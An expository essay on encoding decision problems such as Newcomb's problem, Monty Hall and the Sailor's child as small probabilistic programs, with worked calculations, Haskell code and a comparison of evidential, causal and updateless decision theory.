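# Specifying decision problems as probabilistic programs to compare rival decision theories

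## Decision theories and probabilistic programs: what is being compared

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. In most versions, the agent assigns a value to each outcome, weights it by a probability, and chooses the act with the highest average. The competing theories differ in which probabilities they use. They recommend the same act for most everyday choices, but different acts in a family of thought experiments named after Newcomb's problem. Many of these involve someone who has predicted the agent's choice before the agent makes it.

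Philosophers have mostly stated decision problems in ordinary prose. A smaller group, many of them computer scientists and statisticians, has tried writing them as probabilistic programs or something similar. A probabilistic program is code that draws random values and discards runs that conflict with stated evidence. Each decision theory then becomes a calculation on the program, and people who disagree can at least check that they have the same situation in mind.

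### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, B1 and B2. B1 contains $1, and B2 contains either $10 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B2, and keeps whatever is inside. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts $10 in B2 if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take only B2. The predictor is right 4 times in 5, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. Should it take both boxes or only B2?

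| | Forecast "both" (B2 empty) | Forecast "only B2" (B2 holds $10) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both boxes | $1 | $11 |
| Agent takes only B2 | $0 | $10 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. The small sums and the 80 per cent predictor come from *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024). Most tellings use $1,000 and $1,000,000, often with a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

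The weaker predictor, which is right four times in five, is accurate enough for the two leading theories to recommend different choices. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that they disagree at any accuracy above 55 per cent when the large prize is ten times the small one. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60 per cent accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about how people would behave.

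Neal also spells out conditions that the usual versions leave unstated. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent has ample time to think afterwards and is free to change its mind. It cares only about the money, values each dollar equally, and plays once, so it has no reputation to build. The most demanding condition is that nothing the agent knows about itself should give it reason to think the predictor is more or less accurate about it than about other people. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only about her field of study, and that nearly all her classmates take both boxes. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so she no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

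The argument for taking only B2 starts from the predictor's record. An agent that takes only B2 has probably been predicted to do so, and will probably find $10. An agent that takes both boxes will probably find B2 empty and leave with $1. Past players who took only B2 mostly left with more money than those who took both, and anyone who wants money should prefer to be in the richer group.

The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed. Whatever B2 holds, the agent ends up $1 better off by also taking B1, as each column of the table shows. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act beats the other in every possible state of the world. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside B2 and wants the agent to get as much as possible. She will advise taking both whether B2 is empty or full.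 The agent knows this without hearing from her, so, the argument goes, it should take both. One-boxers do end up richer, but the chapter offers the defenders' reply that business-class passengers are also richer than people in economy, and nobody gets rich by changing seats. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they faced.

Nozick reported that people divided almost evenly on Newcomb's problem, with many thinking the other half was "just being silly". Wolpert and Benford (2010) quote the remark in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* and add that Newcomb would have taken only one box. Fifty-seven years after Nozick's essay, Neal still finds no consensus, and argues for taking both boxes in every version that could be staged with current technology.

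### Expected utility, and three ways to compute it

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. In Newcomb's problem, we can use the dollar amount. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In many problems the right weights depend on the act, so we need conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Among the cases where B holds, it is the share where A also holds.

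*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through an example in which a student decides whether to study for an exam. She gives herself a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and 20 per cent if she does not. If she studies, passing has utility 1 and failing −8. If she does not, she has more fun, so passing has utility 5 and failing −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

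The student might instead have reasoned that if she is going to pass, she would rather not have studied, since 5 beats 1, and that the same is true if she is going to fail, so she should not study. This dominance argument has the same form as the case for taking both boxes, and here it is plainly bad, because studying changes the chance of passing. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning works only when the states of the world are independent of the acts, but the two camps disagree about whether that independence must be causal or probabilistic. The contents of B2 do not depend causally on the agent's choice, but they are correlated with it and so are not probabilistically independent of it. According to the chapter, each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

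This depends on the difference between seeing a variable take a value and setting it to that value. The smoking lesion problem, another standard case, is set in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both the taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Somebody who sees a stranger smoking there should raise their estimate that the stranger has the lesion, and so of cancer, but somebody who forces a stranger to smoke learns nothing about the lesion and should not change their estimate. Seeing corresponds to ordinary conditioning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x = v) for setting, an intervention that fixes the variable from outside without changing anything causally upstream of it.

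Each theory can then be written as one formula. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) presents the formulas together, where E is the expected value and U is utility.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** chooses the act with the highest

E[U | act].

Evidential decision theory treats an act as a piece of news and rates it by how good that news would be. The theory is attractively simple because it needs no notion of cause. Its formula requires only a table of how similar agents chose and how they fared.

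**Causal decision theory (CDT)** chooses the act with the highest

E[U | do(act)].

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. MacDermott and colleagues think the theory's greatest appeal is that choosing an act for any reason other than its effects seems bizarre. The theory also requires more information. To estimate an act's effects from data, an experimenter would have to assign acts to agents at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen.

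**Updateless** choice ranks policies instead of acts. A policy is a rule that gives an act for each thing the agent might observe, and the agent adopts the one with the highest

E[U] under the policy, with no prior updating on what it has observed.

EDT and CDT, by contrast, condition on any observations before they compare acts. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing about the forecast, so a policy there consists of a single act. It still matters that the formula evaluates the policy, because the predictor may have based its forecast on that policy. The idea goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It is related to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function runs.

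### Why write the problem as a program

In *Probabilistic Programming*, Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues define a probabilistic program as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random from distributions and condition the values of variables on observations.

```
car ← uniform{left, middle, right}
observe car ≠ left
return car
```

The code models a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and the player has picked the middle one. The host then slips and knocks open the left door, revealing no car. The first line of code draws the car's position. The second removes every run in which the car was on the left. The third returns the car's position in the remaining runs, where middle and right are equally likely, so the player gains nothing by switching doors.

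Di Lavore and colleagues compare this with the more famous Monty Hall problem, in which the host knows where the car is and deliberately opens a door that hides a goat and is not the player's. The audience again sees the left door open with no car behind it. But the program now needs a line for how the host picks a door, and the car is behind the right-hand door with probability 2/3, so the player should switch. The mathematician Jeffrey Rosenthal has suggested that people who didn't believe the Monty Hall answer may have had the banana peel version in mind. Di Lavore and colleagues attribute much of the controversy over such puzzles to wording that lets readers supply different assumptions, and to the lack of a common formal language in which they would notice the differences.

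Newcomb's problem has ambiguities of this sort too. If four agents in five take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is "right 4 times in 5" but has no skill. Neal notes that Isaac Levi read the accuracy claim in this overall sense in 1975 and concluded that the problem had no determinate solution. The wording used above, "whichever choice the agent makes", removes the ambiguity by fixing the chance of a correct forecast given each choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which came with Python code for its calculations, instead fixes the chance of each choice given the contents of the box. The two specifications agree there only because the box starts out equally likely to be full or empty. A program has to state which of these conditional probabilities it fixes, whereas they are easy to confuse in prose.

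In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains more broadly that decision theorists use different notations and definitions, draw causal diagrams without treating them as mathematical objects, and call probabilities "subjective" without saying how they relate to objective ones. They also claim that one theory does better than another on Newcomb's problem without defining "better". Sjölander's remedy is a system of structural equations, with one assignment per variable, causes on the right and effects on the left. This is close to a program. Program notation mostly adds convenience, because the lines can follow the order of the story and a reader can work out small cases with pen and paper.

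Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's paradox disappears when the problem is stated precisely enough to pick out one game. On their account, the one-boxer and the two-boxer are playing different games, and nobody can play both at once. The one-boxer takes the predictor's accuracy given each choice as fixed and treats the overall probability of each choice as the agent's to set. The two-boxer takes the probability of each forecast as fixed and treats the choice as independent of it. Neal objects that the second game leaves out the problem's defining feature, a predictor with some skill. A causal decision theorist can grant that forecast and choice are correlated and still decline to use the correlation when weighing acts.

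Neal's objection seems right, and it limits what an encoding can do. In the Monty Hall problem, everyone wants the same quantity, the probability of the car's position given what the player has seen, so writing the program settles the argument. In Newcomb's problem, two people can accept every line of a program and still run different queries on it. An encoding may still clarify their dispute. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, find that where CDT does better than EDT, a formal model makes explicit the assumptions behind the difference. A reader can then check whether a given problem satisfies them.

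The comparison also has a practical motive. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-infallible predictors of their behaviour, but MacDermott and colleagues observe that AI systems might do so often, because others can copy or inspect their source code or weights.

To encode a decision problem, the programmer first writes one line for each thing the agent is unsure of, giving its probabilities. The programmer then decides whether the predictor's forecast depends on the choice itself, some earlier disposition of the agent, or the agent's whole policy, which is seldom clear from the English text. Each theory then gets its own query, which conditions on the act, intervenes on it, or runs the program under each policy in turn. Comparing the answers makes sense only after these steps and, as Sjölander insists, requires a stated measure of success. The last step is to give the problem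 to an AI agent and check its choice against what each theory recommends.

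## Writing chance and evidence as a program

A program in the language of Di Lavore and colleagues is a list of statements, and there are only three kinds.

A sampling statement, x ← d, draws a value from the distribution d and stores it in x. The distribution may depend on variables drawn earlier, as when a game-show host's choice of which door to open depends on where the car is. An ordinary calculation counts as sampling from a distribution that gives one value probability 1. Each variable is assigned a value only once.

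An observe statement removes every run in which its condition fails. Formally, the condition must be an equation between two variables, but other conditions can be rewritten in this form. For example, to observe that the car is not on the left, the programmer computes a true-or-false variable for "the car is on the left" and observes that it equals false.

A return statement ends the program and names the variables whose values the reader wants.

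### Keeping track of the runs

Someone working through a program by hand keeps a list of the possible runs so far, with the probability of each. This list is a finite subdistribution. A finite subdistribution on a set X is a function σ that gives each element x a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. Only finitely many of these numbers are nonzero, and they sum to at most 1. If they sum to exactly 1, σ is an ordinary probability distribution. Any shortfall from 1 is the total probability of the runs that observe statements have removed.

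A sampling statement splits each run into one run for every value it could draw, and multiplies the run's probability by the probability of that value. An observe statement restricts the subdistribution σ to the set U of runs where its condition holds. The new subdistribution agrees with σ on U and is 0 elsewhere, so the total probability may fall. A return statement drops the variables it does not name and adds together the probabilities of runs that no longer differ.

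The total probability left at the end is the program's validity, v = Σ σ(x), which is the probability that a run passes every observation. Normalisation divides each remaining probability by v to give the posterior, the distribution that someone who has seen the evidence should hold.

### Monty Hall and Monty Fall

In the Monty Hall problem, the host deliberately reveals a goat. If the car is behind the player's door, the middle one, the host can open either of the other two and picks one at random. As before, the left door opens.

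```
car ← uniform{left, middle, right}
host ← case car of
         left   ↦ right
         middle ↦ uniform{left, right}
         right  ↦ left
observe host = left
return car
```

The first statement produces three runs with probability 1/3 each. The second adds the door the host opens. When the car is on the left or the right, the host can open only one door, so only the run with the car in the middle splits into two.

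| Car | Host opens | Probability | After `observe host = left` |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | 1/3 | removed |
| middle | left | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| middle | right | 1/6 | removed |
| right | left | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The surviving runs have probabilities 1/6 and 1/3, so the validity is 1/2. Dividing each probability by 1/2 gives a 1/3 probability that the car is behind the middle door and a 2/3 probability that it is behind the right-hand door.

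Casual tellings often leave out how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. Suppose the host opens the left door with probability p in that case. The run with the car in the middle survives with probability p/3 and the run with the car on the right survives with probability 1/3, so the right-hand door hides the car with probability 1/(1 + p). This is 2/3 when p is 1/2. It falls to 1/2 if the host always opens the left door when possible, and rises to 1 if the host opens it only when forced to. Switching never lowers the player's chance of winning, but the exact probability depends on p, which the programmer has to supply.

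The earlier program for the banana-peel version, known as Monty Fall, has no line for the host. Its one observation removes one run in three, so the validity is 2/3 and each remaining door gets 1/2. A fuller program has the host fall against the left or the right door at random, whatever is behind it:

```
car ← uniform{left, middle, right}
host ← uniform{left, right}
observe host = left
observe car ≠ left
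return car
```

Now there are six runs, each with probability 1/6, and two are consistent with the evidence. The validity drops to 1/3 because the program also counts the chance that the host hits the left door, but the posterior is still 1/2 and 1/2. Validity therefore depends on how much of the scenario the programmer includes.

The longer program also allows an exact comparison with Monty Hall. Adding `observe car ≠ left` to the Monty Hall program does not change its result, because that host never reveals the car. The two programs then differ only in the line that chooses the host's door, which depends on the car's location in Monty Hall but not in Monty Fall.

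Writing two stories as programs can also show that they pose the same problem. In the Three Prisoners problem, a governor pardons one of A, B and C at random. A asks the warden to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the warden, who never lies, names B. The program is the Monty Hall program with new names. The pardoned prisoner replaces the car, the warden's reply replaces the host's door, and A replaces the middle door. A's chance of a pardon stays at 1/3, and C's rises to 2/3.

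### The Sailor's child

The next problem has caused more argument because the evidence includes the agent's own existence. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports, A and B, and tosses a fair coin. On tails, he has one child in each port. On heads, he has one child, in whichever port comes first in a guidebook he has never read. A child of his in port A knows all this but has not seen the guidebook and does not know whether there is a child in port B. How likely is it that this child is the sailor's only child?

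```
coin ← uniform{heads, tails}
guide ← uniform{A, B}
ports ← case (coin, guide) of
          (heads, A) ↦ {A}
          (heads, B) ↦ {B}
          (tails, A) ↦ {A, B}
          (tails, B) ↦ {A, B}
observe A ∈ ports
return coin
```

The program has four equally likely runs. The observe statement removes the run where the coin lands heads and the guidebook lists B first. The remaining runs have a total probability of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, which gives a validity of 3/4. Dividing 1/4 by 3/4 gives a probability of 1/3 that the child is the only one. Without the observe statement, that probability would be 1/2.

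Di Lavore and colleagues describe the problem as equivalent to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or twice, and the sleeper must say on waking how likely heads is. Philosophers have defended both 1/3 and 1/2. Di Lavore and colleagues treat the child's existence like any other evidence. The program cannot refute someone who thinks that one's own existence is not evidence, but it shows which line that person must reject. That line is hard to reject in the sailor's case, because a stranger who learned that the sailor had a child in port A would also conclude that heads had probability 1/3, and the child surely knows as much as the stranger. Whether this argument applies to Sleeping Beauty depends on whether the two puzzles are equivalent.

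### Chaining the lines together

A line of a program can be seen as a function f that takes a value x and gives a subdistribution f(y | x) over possible values y. The next line, g, takes a single y as input, but f gives a whole subdistribution. The subdistribution monad makes it possible to chain f and g. Functional programmers use monads to chain functions whose outputs carry extra structure, such as a set of probabilities or the possibility of an error. A monad can be built from two operations.

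The unit turns a plain value x into the subdistribution that gives x probability 1. The Kleisli extension turns f into a function that accepts a subdistribution σ as its input:

f\*(σ)(y) = Σₓ σ(x) · f(y | x).

Applying f and then g, written f ; g, therefore gives

(f ; g)(z | x) = Σᵧ f(y | x) · g(z | y).

This is the usual rule for averaging over an unknown intermediate value. In Monty Hall it gives the probability that the host opens the left door as 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, the validity found above. g cannot restore probability that f has lost, because g acts only on what remains. A whole program denotes the map from inputs to subdistributions obtained by chaining all its lines. The programs above take no input, so each denotes a single subdistribution.

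A subdistribution can also be treated as an ordinary distribution with one extra outcome, "failure". *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* builds the subdistribution monad this way, by combining the distribution monad with the Maybe monad, which programmers use for calculations that may return nothing.

In *Partializations of Markov categories*, Shah Mohammed (2025) studies random processes that are defined for some inputs and undefined for others, and warns that they combine differently from subdistributions. If the first step has any chance of producing an input that the second cannot handle, the whole combination is undefined. Under this rule, known as black-hole semantics, the Monty Hall program would return nothing, because the host might have opened the right-hand door. To represent learning from evidence, a program has to drop the failed runs and keep the rest.

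### When to normalise

A reader working by hand may prefer to rescale after every observation, so that the probabilities always sum to 1. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that this is safe. If n(f) is the normalised version of f, then

n(n(f) ; g) = n(f ; g).

A longer Monty Hall program, in which the player's door is also random, illustrates the result. Observing that the player picked the middle door leaves 1/3 of the probability, and observing that the host opened the left door leaves half of that. Rescaling once at the end means dividing by 1/6, while rescaling after each observation means dividing by 1/3 and then by 1/2. Either way, the car is behind the middle door with probability 1/3 and behind the right door with probability 2/3.

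Normalising the later part of a program before joining it to the earlier part is a mistake, because n(f) ; n(g) can differ from n(f ; g). They differ in the original Monty Hall program, where f draws the car's position, and g takes that position, chooses the host's door, observes that it is the left one and returns the position.

| Car's position | Probability of surviving g | After normalising g separately |
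|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | no run to rescale |
| middle | 1/2 | 1 |
| right | 1 | 1 |

Chaining f with g gives the middle 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and the right 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, as before. Chaining f with the normalised g gives both positions 1/3, for a total of 2/3, and a final rescaling gives 1/2 each. These are the numbers for Monty Fall. The evidence favours the right door because the host was certain to open the left door if the car was on the right, but only half as likely to if it was in the middle. Normalising g separately for each position removes that difference.

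Practical systems also rely on the safe form of early normalisation. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) cites a paper in which Sam Staton and colleagues recommend renormalising and resampling whenever a program has reweighted its runs.

### Rewriting a program safely

Two programmers may write the same problem in different ways, and it helps to know which differences can matter. Di Lavore and colleagues answer this by proving that their notation is the internal language of copy-discard-compare categories.

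A category of this kind is a collection of processes that can run one after another or side by side. The name refers to three things a process can do with values:

- Copying sends one value to two later steps, as when a program uses a variable twice.
- Discarding ignores a value, as a return statement does with any variable it leaves out.
- Comparing takes two values, passes one on if they are equal, and otherwise removes the run.

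These operations follow a few rules. Copying a value and comparing the copies is the same as doing nothing. After `observe x = y`, the programmer may write x in place of y. The programmer may also swap two neighbouring lines if neither uses a variable that the other sets. Tossing a coin and copying the result is different from tossing two coins, so one cannot replace the other. The programmer also may not delete a line just because the return statement does not use its variable. For example, the Monty Hall program does not return the host's door, but without the line that sets it there would be nothing to observe.

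According to the theorem, the rules yield exactly the equations that hold in every copy-discard-compare category. Subdistributions form one such category, so rewriting a program by the rules never changes its answer. But two programs can have the same answer even when the rules cannot turn one into the other. For example, tossing a fair coin, then turning it over if a second fair coin lands heads, is equivalent to a single fair toss, but proving this takes arithmetic that the rules do not contain. Di Lavore and colleagues could have added axioms for mixing probabilities, but they point out that this would exclude many other models, including continuous probability.

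None of this shows that a program correctly represents its story. Under the swapping rule, if the lines for a prediction and a choice do not depend on each other, the programmer can put either first without changing the program's meaning, so the order of the lines cannot record that the predictor moved first. For a theory that uses the order of events, the program must record that order in another way, such as a line in which one variable depends on another.

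Programs without observe statements correspond exactly to network diagrams with a box for each statement and a wire for each variable. These diagrams are closely related to Bayesian networks, which statisticians draw to show which variables depend on which. The order of the program's statements is just one way of listing the boxes so that each comes after its inputs.

### Evidence that should have been impossible

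If the programmer changes the observation in Monty Hall to `observe host = middle`, no run satisfies it, because the player chose the middle door and the host never opens the player's door. The validity is therefore 0, and normalisation would require dividing by zero.

The formal definition of normalisation doesn't help here. If v(x) is the validity of f on input x, then n(f) must satisfy

f(y | x) = v(x) · n(f)(y | x).

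When v(x) is 0, both sides are 0 for any n(f), so every distribution over the car's position qualifies as a posterior. Some presentations leave the result undefined, some set it to 0 by convention, and others allow an arbitrary distribution. A programmer who needs an answer in this case has to supply it.

In *Order in Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore, Román and colleagues (2025) likewise treat updating as impossible when the evidence is incompatible with the agent's prior beliefs. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, updating on possible evidence makes that evidence more probable. An observe statement is the extreme case because it makes the evidence certain, so repeating it immediately afterwards rules out nothing more.

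Evidential decision theory conditions on each act the agent might choose, so zero-probability evidence is a problem for it. If a program gives an act zero probability, that act's expected utility is undefined and can't be compared with that of the other acts. Di Lavore and colleagues avoid this problem in their Newcomb programs by drawing the choice uniformly, so that both acts have positive probability.

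### Exact values of continuous quantities

Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty even when the observed event is possible. Suppose the temperature of a room follows a normal distribution with mean 20 and variance 1. A thermometer adds an independent normal error, also with variance 1, and reads 22. Every exact reading, including 22, had probability 0 beforehand, so an observe statement that compares the reading with 22 removes every run.

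Statisticians handle this case easily. They replace probabilities with densities, which measure how concentrated the probability is near a value, and apply Bayes' rule:

p(t | r) = p(r | t) · p(t) / ∫ p(r | s) · p(s) ds.

Let t be the true temperature and r the reading. The posterior mean of t is 21, halfway between the original estimate and the observed reading. The difficulty is that a program can't condition on the reading by testing whether r equals the observed value, because any single value of a continuous variable has probability zero.

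A Markov category is an abstract setting for random processes that always return a result, so their probabilities sum to 1. Partial Markov categories remove this restriction by also allowing processes that can fail. They still require that any joint distribution can be split into the distribution of one variable and the conditional distribution of the other, which is needed for inference. The 2023 paper on evidential decision theory introduced the framework, and the 2025 extended version rebuilt its treatment of exact observations.

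Di Lavore and colleagues add an operation for observing that a variable has one particular known value, instead of comparing two arbitrary values. Its only rule is that once a program has observed that r is 22, later lines may use 22 in place of r. They prove that any program with such observations can be rearranged into two parts, one that does all the observing and one that is an ordinary random process giving the normalised answer. That process comes from conditional distributions in the original Markov category, which avoids dividing by zero. In the thermometer example, the calculation reduces to Bayes' rule for densities.

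### What larger languages add

The small language has no statement for an intervention, so the programmer has to intervene by replacing the line that sets the variable. The language also has no loops or recursion, and its variables cannot hold functions. A program can still compare a few policies by giving each one a name and a table of the acts it recommends, but it cannot directly represent a predictor that receives the agent's program and runs it.

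Larger probabilistic languages remove some of these limits. Many replace observe with a statement called score, which multiplies a run's probability by a factor instead of keeping or removing the run. Tweag (2019), a software company, explains how this works in the Haskell library monad-bayes. The factor changes how likely one sample is relative to another. Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms can then approximate the posterior by comparing two samples at a time, without listing every possible run, which makes very large models manageable.

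For a small decision problem, score adds little. To weight a run by 4/5, a programmer can draw a variable that is true with probability 4/5, then observe that it is true. Di Lavore and colleagues use this method to represent a predictor that is right four times in five. When there are only a few runs to list, exact fractions are also easier to check than samples.

Allowing functions as values would be more useful, because a policy is a function from observations to acts. But standard probability theory has no satisfactory general way to put a probability distribution on all the functions between two continuous spaces. Chris Heunen, Ohad Kammar, Sam Staton and Hongseok Yang introduced quasi-Borel spaces in 2017 to solve this problem. With them, a program can draw a policy at random and pass it to a predictor, even when the agent's observations are continuous.

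WebPPL, a probabilistic language based on JavaScript, also allows recursion and lets one program compute a posterior inside another. This suits problems in which the predictor simulates an agent who is reasoning about the predictor. In the small language, the final result is normalised outside the program, but languages that allow inference within inference need a normalisation operation that programs can call.

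This extra power makes programs harder to check by hand. The small language seems better for Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles, where a few variables take two or three values each, because a reader can inspect every run.

### The Haskell version

Di Lavore and colleagues also wrote an implementation in Haskell, a functional programming language whose own notation inspired theirs. A note on Román's website, *verifying probabilistic code from ChatGPT in observe*, describes its two main operations. The function `uniform` takes a list and gives each item the same probability, and `observe` takes a condition that is true or false. With these, Monty Hall looks much as it did above:

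```
opens L = return R
opens M = uniform [L, R]
opens R = return L

montyHall = do
  car  <- uniform [L, M, R]
  host <- opens car
  observe (host == L)
  return car
```

The 2023 paper on evidential decision theory prints the code of an earlier library, which follows the mathematics directly. The library represents a subdistribution as a function from values to exact fractions. To chain two steps, it sums over every possible intermediate value, as the Kleisli extension requires. It works only for types with finitely many values, since it has to go through them all. It normalises only when it displays a result, and a comment in the code describes the normalisation as "just a pretty printing".

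The word `do` in the Haskell program introduces a block of statements to run in sequence. It is unrelated to Pearl's do(x = v), and the block above contains no intervention. To avoid this confusion, Di Lavore and colleagues call their style "arrow notation", although Haskell programmers sometimes call it do-notation.

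## Writing the predictor and computing the evidential answer

The predictor is the hard part of Newcomb's problem to encode. "Right 4 times in 5, whichever choice the agent makes" describes how the prediction relates to the choice, but not how that relation arises. A program has to produce the relation, and there are at least four ways to write code that does this.

In the programs below, `both` means taking both boxes and `one` means taking only B2. The expression `4/5 both + 1/5 one` is the distribution that gives `both` with probability 4/5 and `one` with probability 1/5.

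### Four programs for one predictor

Di Lavore and colleagues use a post-selection program. It draws the prediction and the choice independently, then discards runs so that the two match as often as the predictor's accuracy requires.

```
prediction ← uniform{both, one}
choice ← uniform{both, one}
keep ← case (prediction, choice) of
         (both, both) ↦ 4/5 true + 1/5 false
         (one, one)   ↦ 4/5 true + 1/5 false
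         (both, one)  ↦ 1/5 true + 4/5 false
         (one, both)  ↦ 1/5 true + 4/5 false
observe keep = true
return (prediction, choice)
```

Each combination of prediction and choice starts with probability 1/4. After the observe statement, each matching combination has weight 1/4 × 4/5 = 1/5 and each mismatched one has weight 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The validity is 1/2, so normalisation doubles these weights to 0.4 and 0.1. Di Lavore and colleagues call the third variable "correctness", which is slightly misleading because the variable is true in some runs where the predictor is wrong.

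The prediction-first model in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* draws the state of the opaque box, full or empty, and then a choice that tends to match it. The box is full exactly when the predictor has forecast `one`, so the program can draw the prediction instead of the box's state.

```
prediction ← uniform{both, one}
choice ← case prediction of
           both ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
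           one  ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
return (prediction, choice)
```

Two of MacDermott and colleagues' graphs for Newcomb's problem correspond to the remaining two programs. The graph with an arrow from the decision to the prediction corresponds to the choice-first program.

```
choice ← uniform{both, one}
prediction ← case choice of
               both ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
               one  ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
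return (prediction, choice)
```

The other graph has an extra variable, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, with arrows to both the decision and the prediction. This gives the common-cause program.

```
disposition ← uniform{both, one}
choice ← disposition
prediction ← case disposition of
               both ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
               one  ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
return (prediction, choice)
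```

None of the last three programs discards any runs. In each, a matching combination has probability 1/2 × 4/5 = 0.4 and a mismatched one has 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1. All four programs therefore give the same joint distribution:

| | Prediction `both` | Prediction `one` |
|---|---|---|
| Choice `both` | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Choice `one` | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The common-cause program puts all the error in the predictor, which misreads one disposition in five. The programmer could instead have the predictor read every disposition correctly and the agent act against its disposition one time in five. The two could also share the error, each departing from the disposition about 11 per cent of the time. All three versions would produce the same table.

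### Observing each act

To compute the evidential answer, the programmer adds the payoffs to any of the four programs, observes one of the acts and returns the payoff. For taking both boxes, these lines replace the return statement:

```
payoff ← case (prediction, choice) of
           (both, both) ↦ $1
           (one, both)  ↦ $11
           (both, one)  ↦ $0
           (one, one)   ↦ $10
observe choice = both
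return payoff
```

The observation leaves the top row of the table. Dividing 0.4 and 0.1 by their sum gives a 4/5 chance of $1 and a 1/5 chance of $11, so the expected payoff is

4/5 × $1 + 1/5 × $11 = $3.

Observing `choice = one` instead leaves the bottom row, and the expected payoff is

4/5 × $10 + 1/5 × $0 = $8.

EDT therefore recommends taking only B2.

For a perfect predictor, Di Lavore and colleagues drop the `keep` variable and write `observe prediction = choice`. This leaves only the two combinations in which the prediction matches the choice, so taking both boxes yields $1 for certain and taking only B2 yields $10. They comment that an imperfect predictor makes one-boxing less sensible. The advantage of one-boxing shrinks from $9 to $5, but it is still the recommended choice.

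The programmer has to normalise before comparing the two acts. Suppose the choice-first program drew `both` with probability 9/10. Without normalisation, the averages would be 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 for taking both boxes and 0.1 × $8 = $0.80 for taking only B2. The second figure is lower only because the program rarely draws that choice. Normalisation divides each figure by the probability of its act, which gives $3 and $8.

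### How accurate the predictor must be

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, L the large prize and s the small one. Taking only B2 has an expected payoff of pL. Taking both boxes yields s for certain, plus L whenever the predictor is wrong, which comes to s + (1 − p)L. EDT recommends taking only B2 when

pL > s + (1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + s/(2L).

With prizes of $1 and $10, the threshold is 0.55, where both acts are worth $5.50. Neal gives the same figure for prizes in this ratio. With the traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* states the same result as a requirement that ε be below 49.95 per cent. The paper introduces ε as the predictor's accuracy, but in its formulas ε is the error rate.

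A predictor may also be better at recognising one kind of agent than the other. If it is right about a share p₁ of the agents that take only B2 and a share p₂ of those that take both, the condition becomes

p₁ + p₂ > 1 + s/L.

With the small prizes, EDT recommends taking one box only if the two accuracies add up to more than 1.1. A predictor that always forecasts `both` has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, which add up to 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it should when the forecast carries no information about the choice.

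### Why EDT gives one answer for all four programs

For each act, EDT computes

E[U | act] = Σ P(prediction | act) · U(prediction, act),

where the sum runs over the two predictions. The conditional probabilities come from the joint distribution, and the payoffs are the same in every program. Two programs with the same joint distribution must therefore receive the same evidential answer, however they produce it.

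For the same reason, an evidential decision theorist could work from a record of past players instead of a program. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 past players took only B2, and 400 of them found it full. The other 500 took both boxes, and 100 of them found B2 full. The one-boxers averaged $8 and the two-boxers $3. Any of the four programs could have generated this record, so the theorist cannot tell from it which program describes the predictor.

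Nor would a larger record help to decide between the prediction-first and choice-first programs. As Wolpert and Benford note, there are two ways to split a joint distribution over a prediction g and a choice y:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y) = P(y | g) · P(g).

Both are available whatever the probabilities are. The choice-first program follows the first and the prediction-first program follows the second. The two-boxer's game in Wolpert and Benford's analysis also uses the second, but it is a different program because its choice is independent of the prediction. They prove that the choice cannot be independent of the prediction if the predictor's accuracy is above one half for each choice, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. In the table above, the choice depends on the prediction, since it is `both` with probability 0.8 after one prediction and 0.2 after the other.

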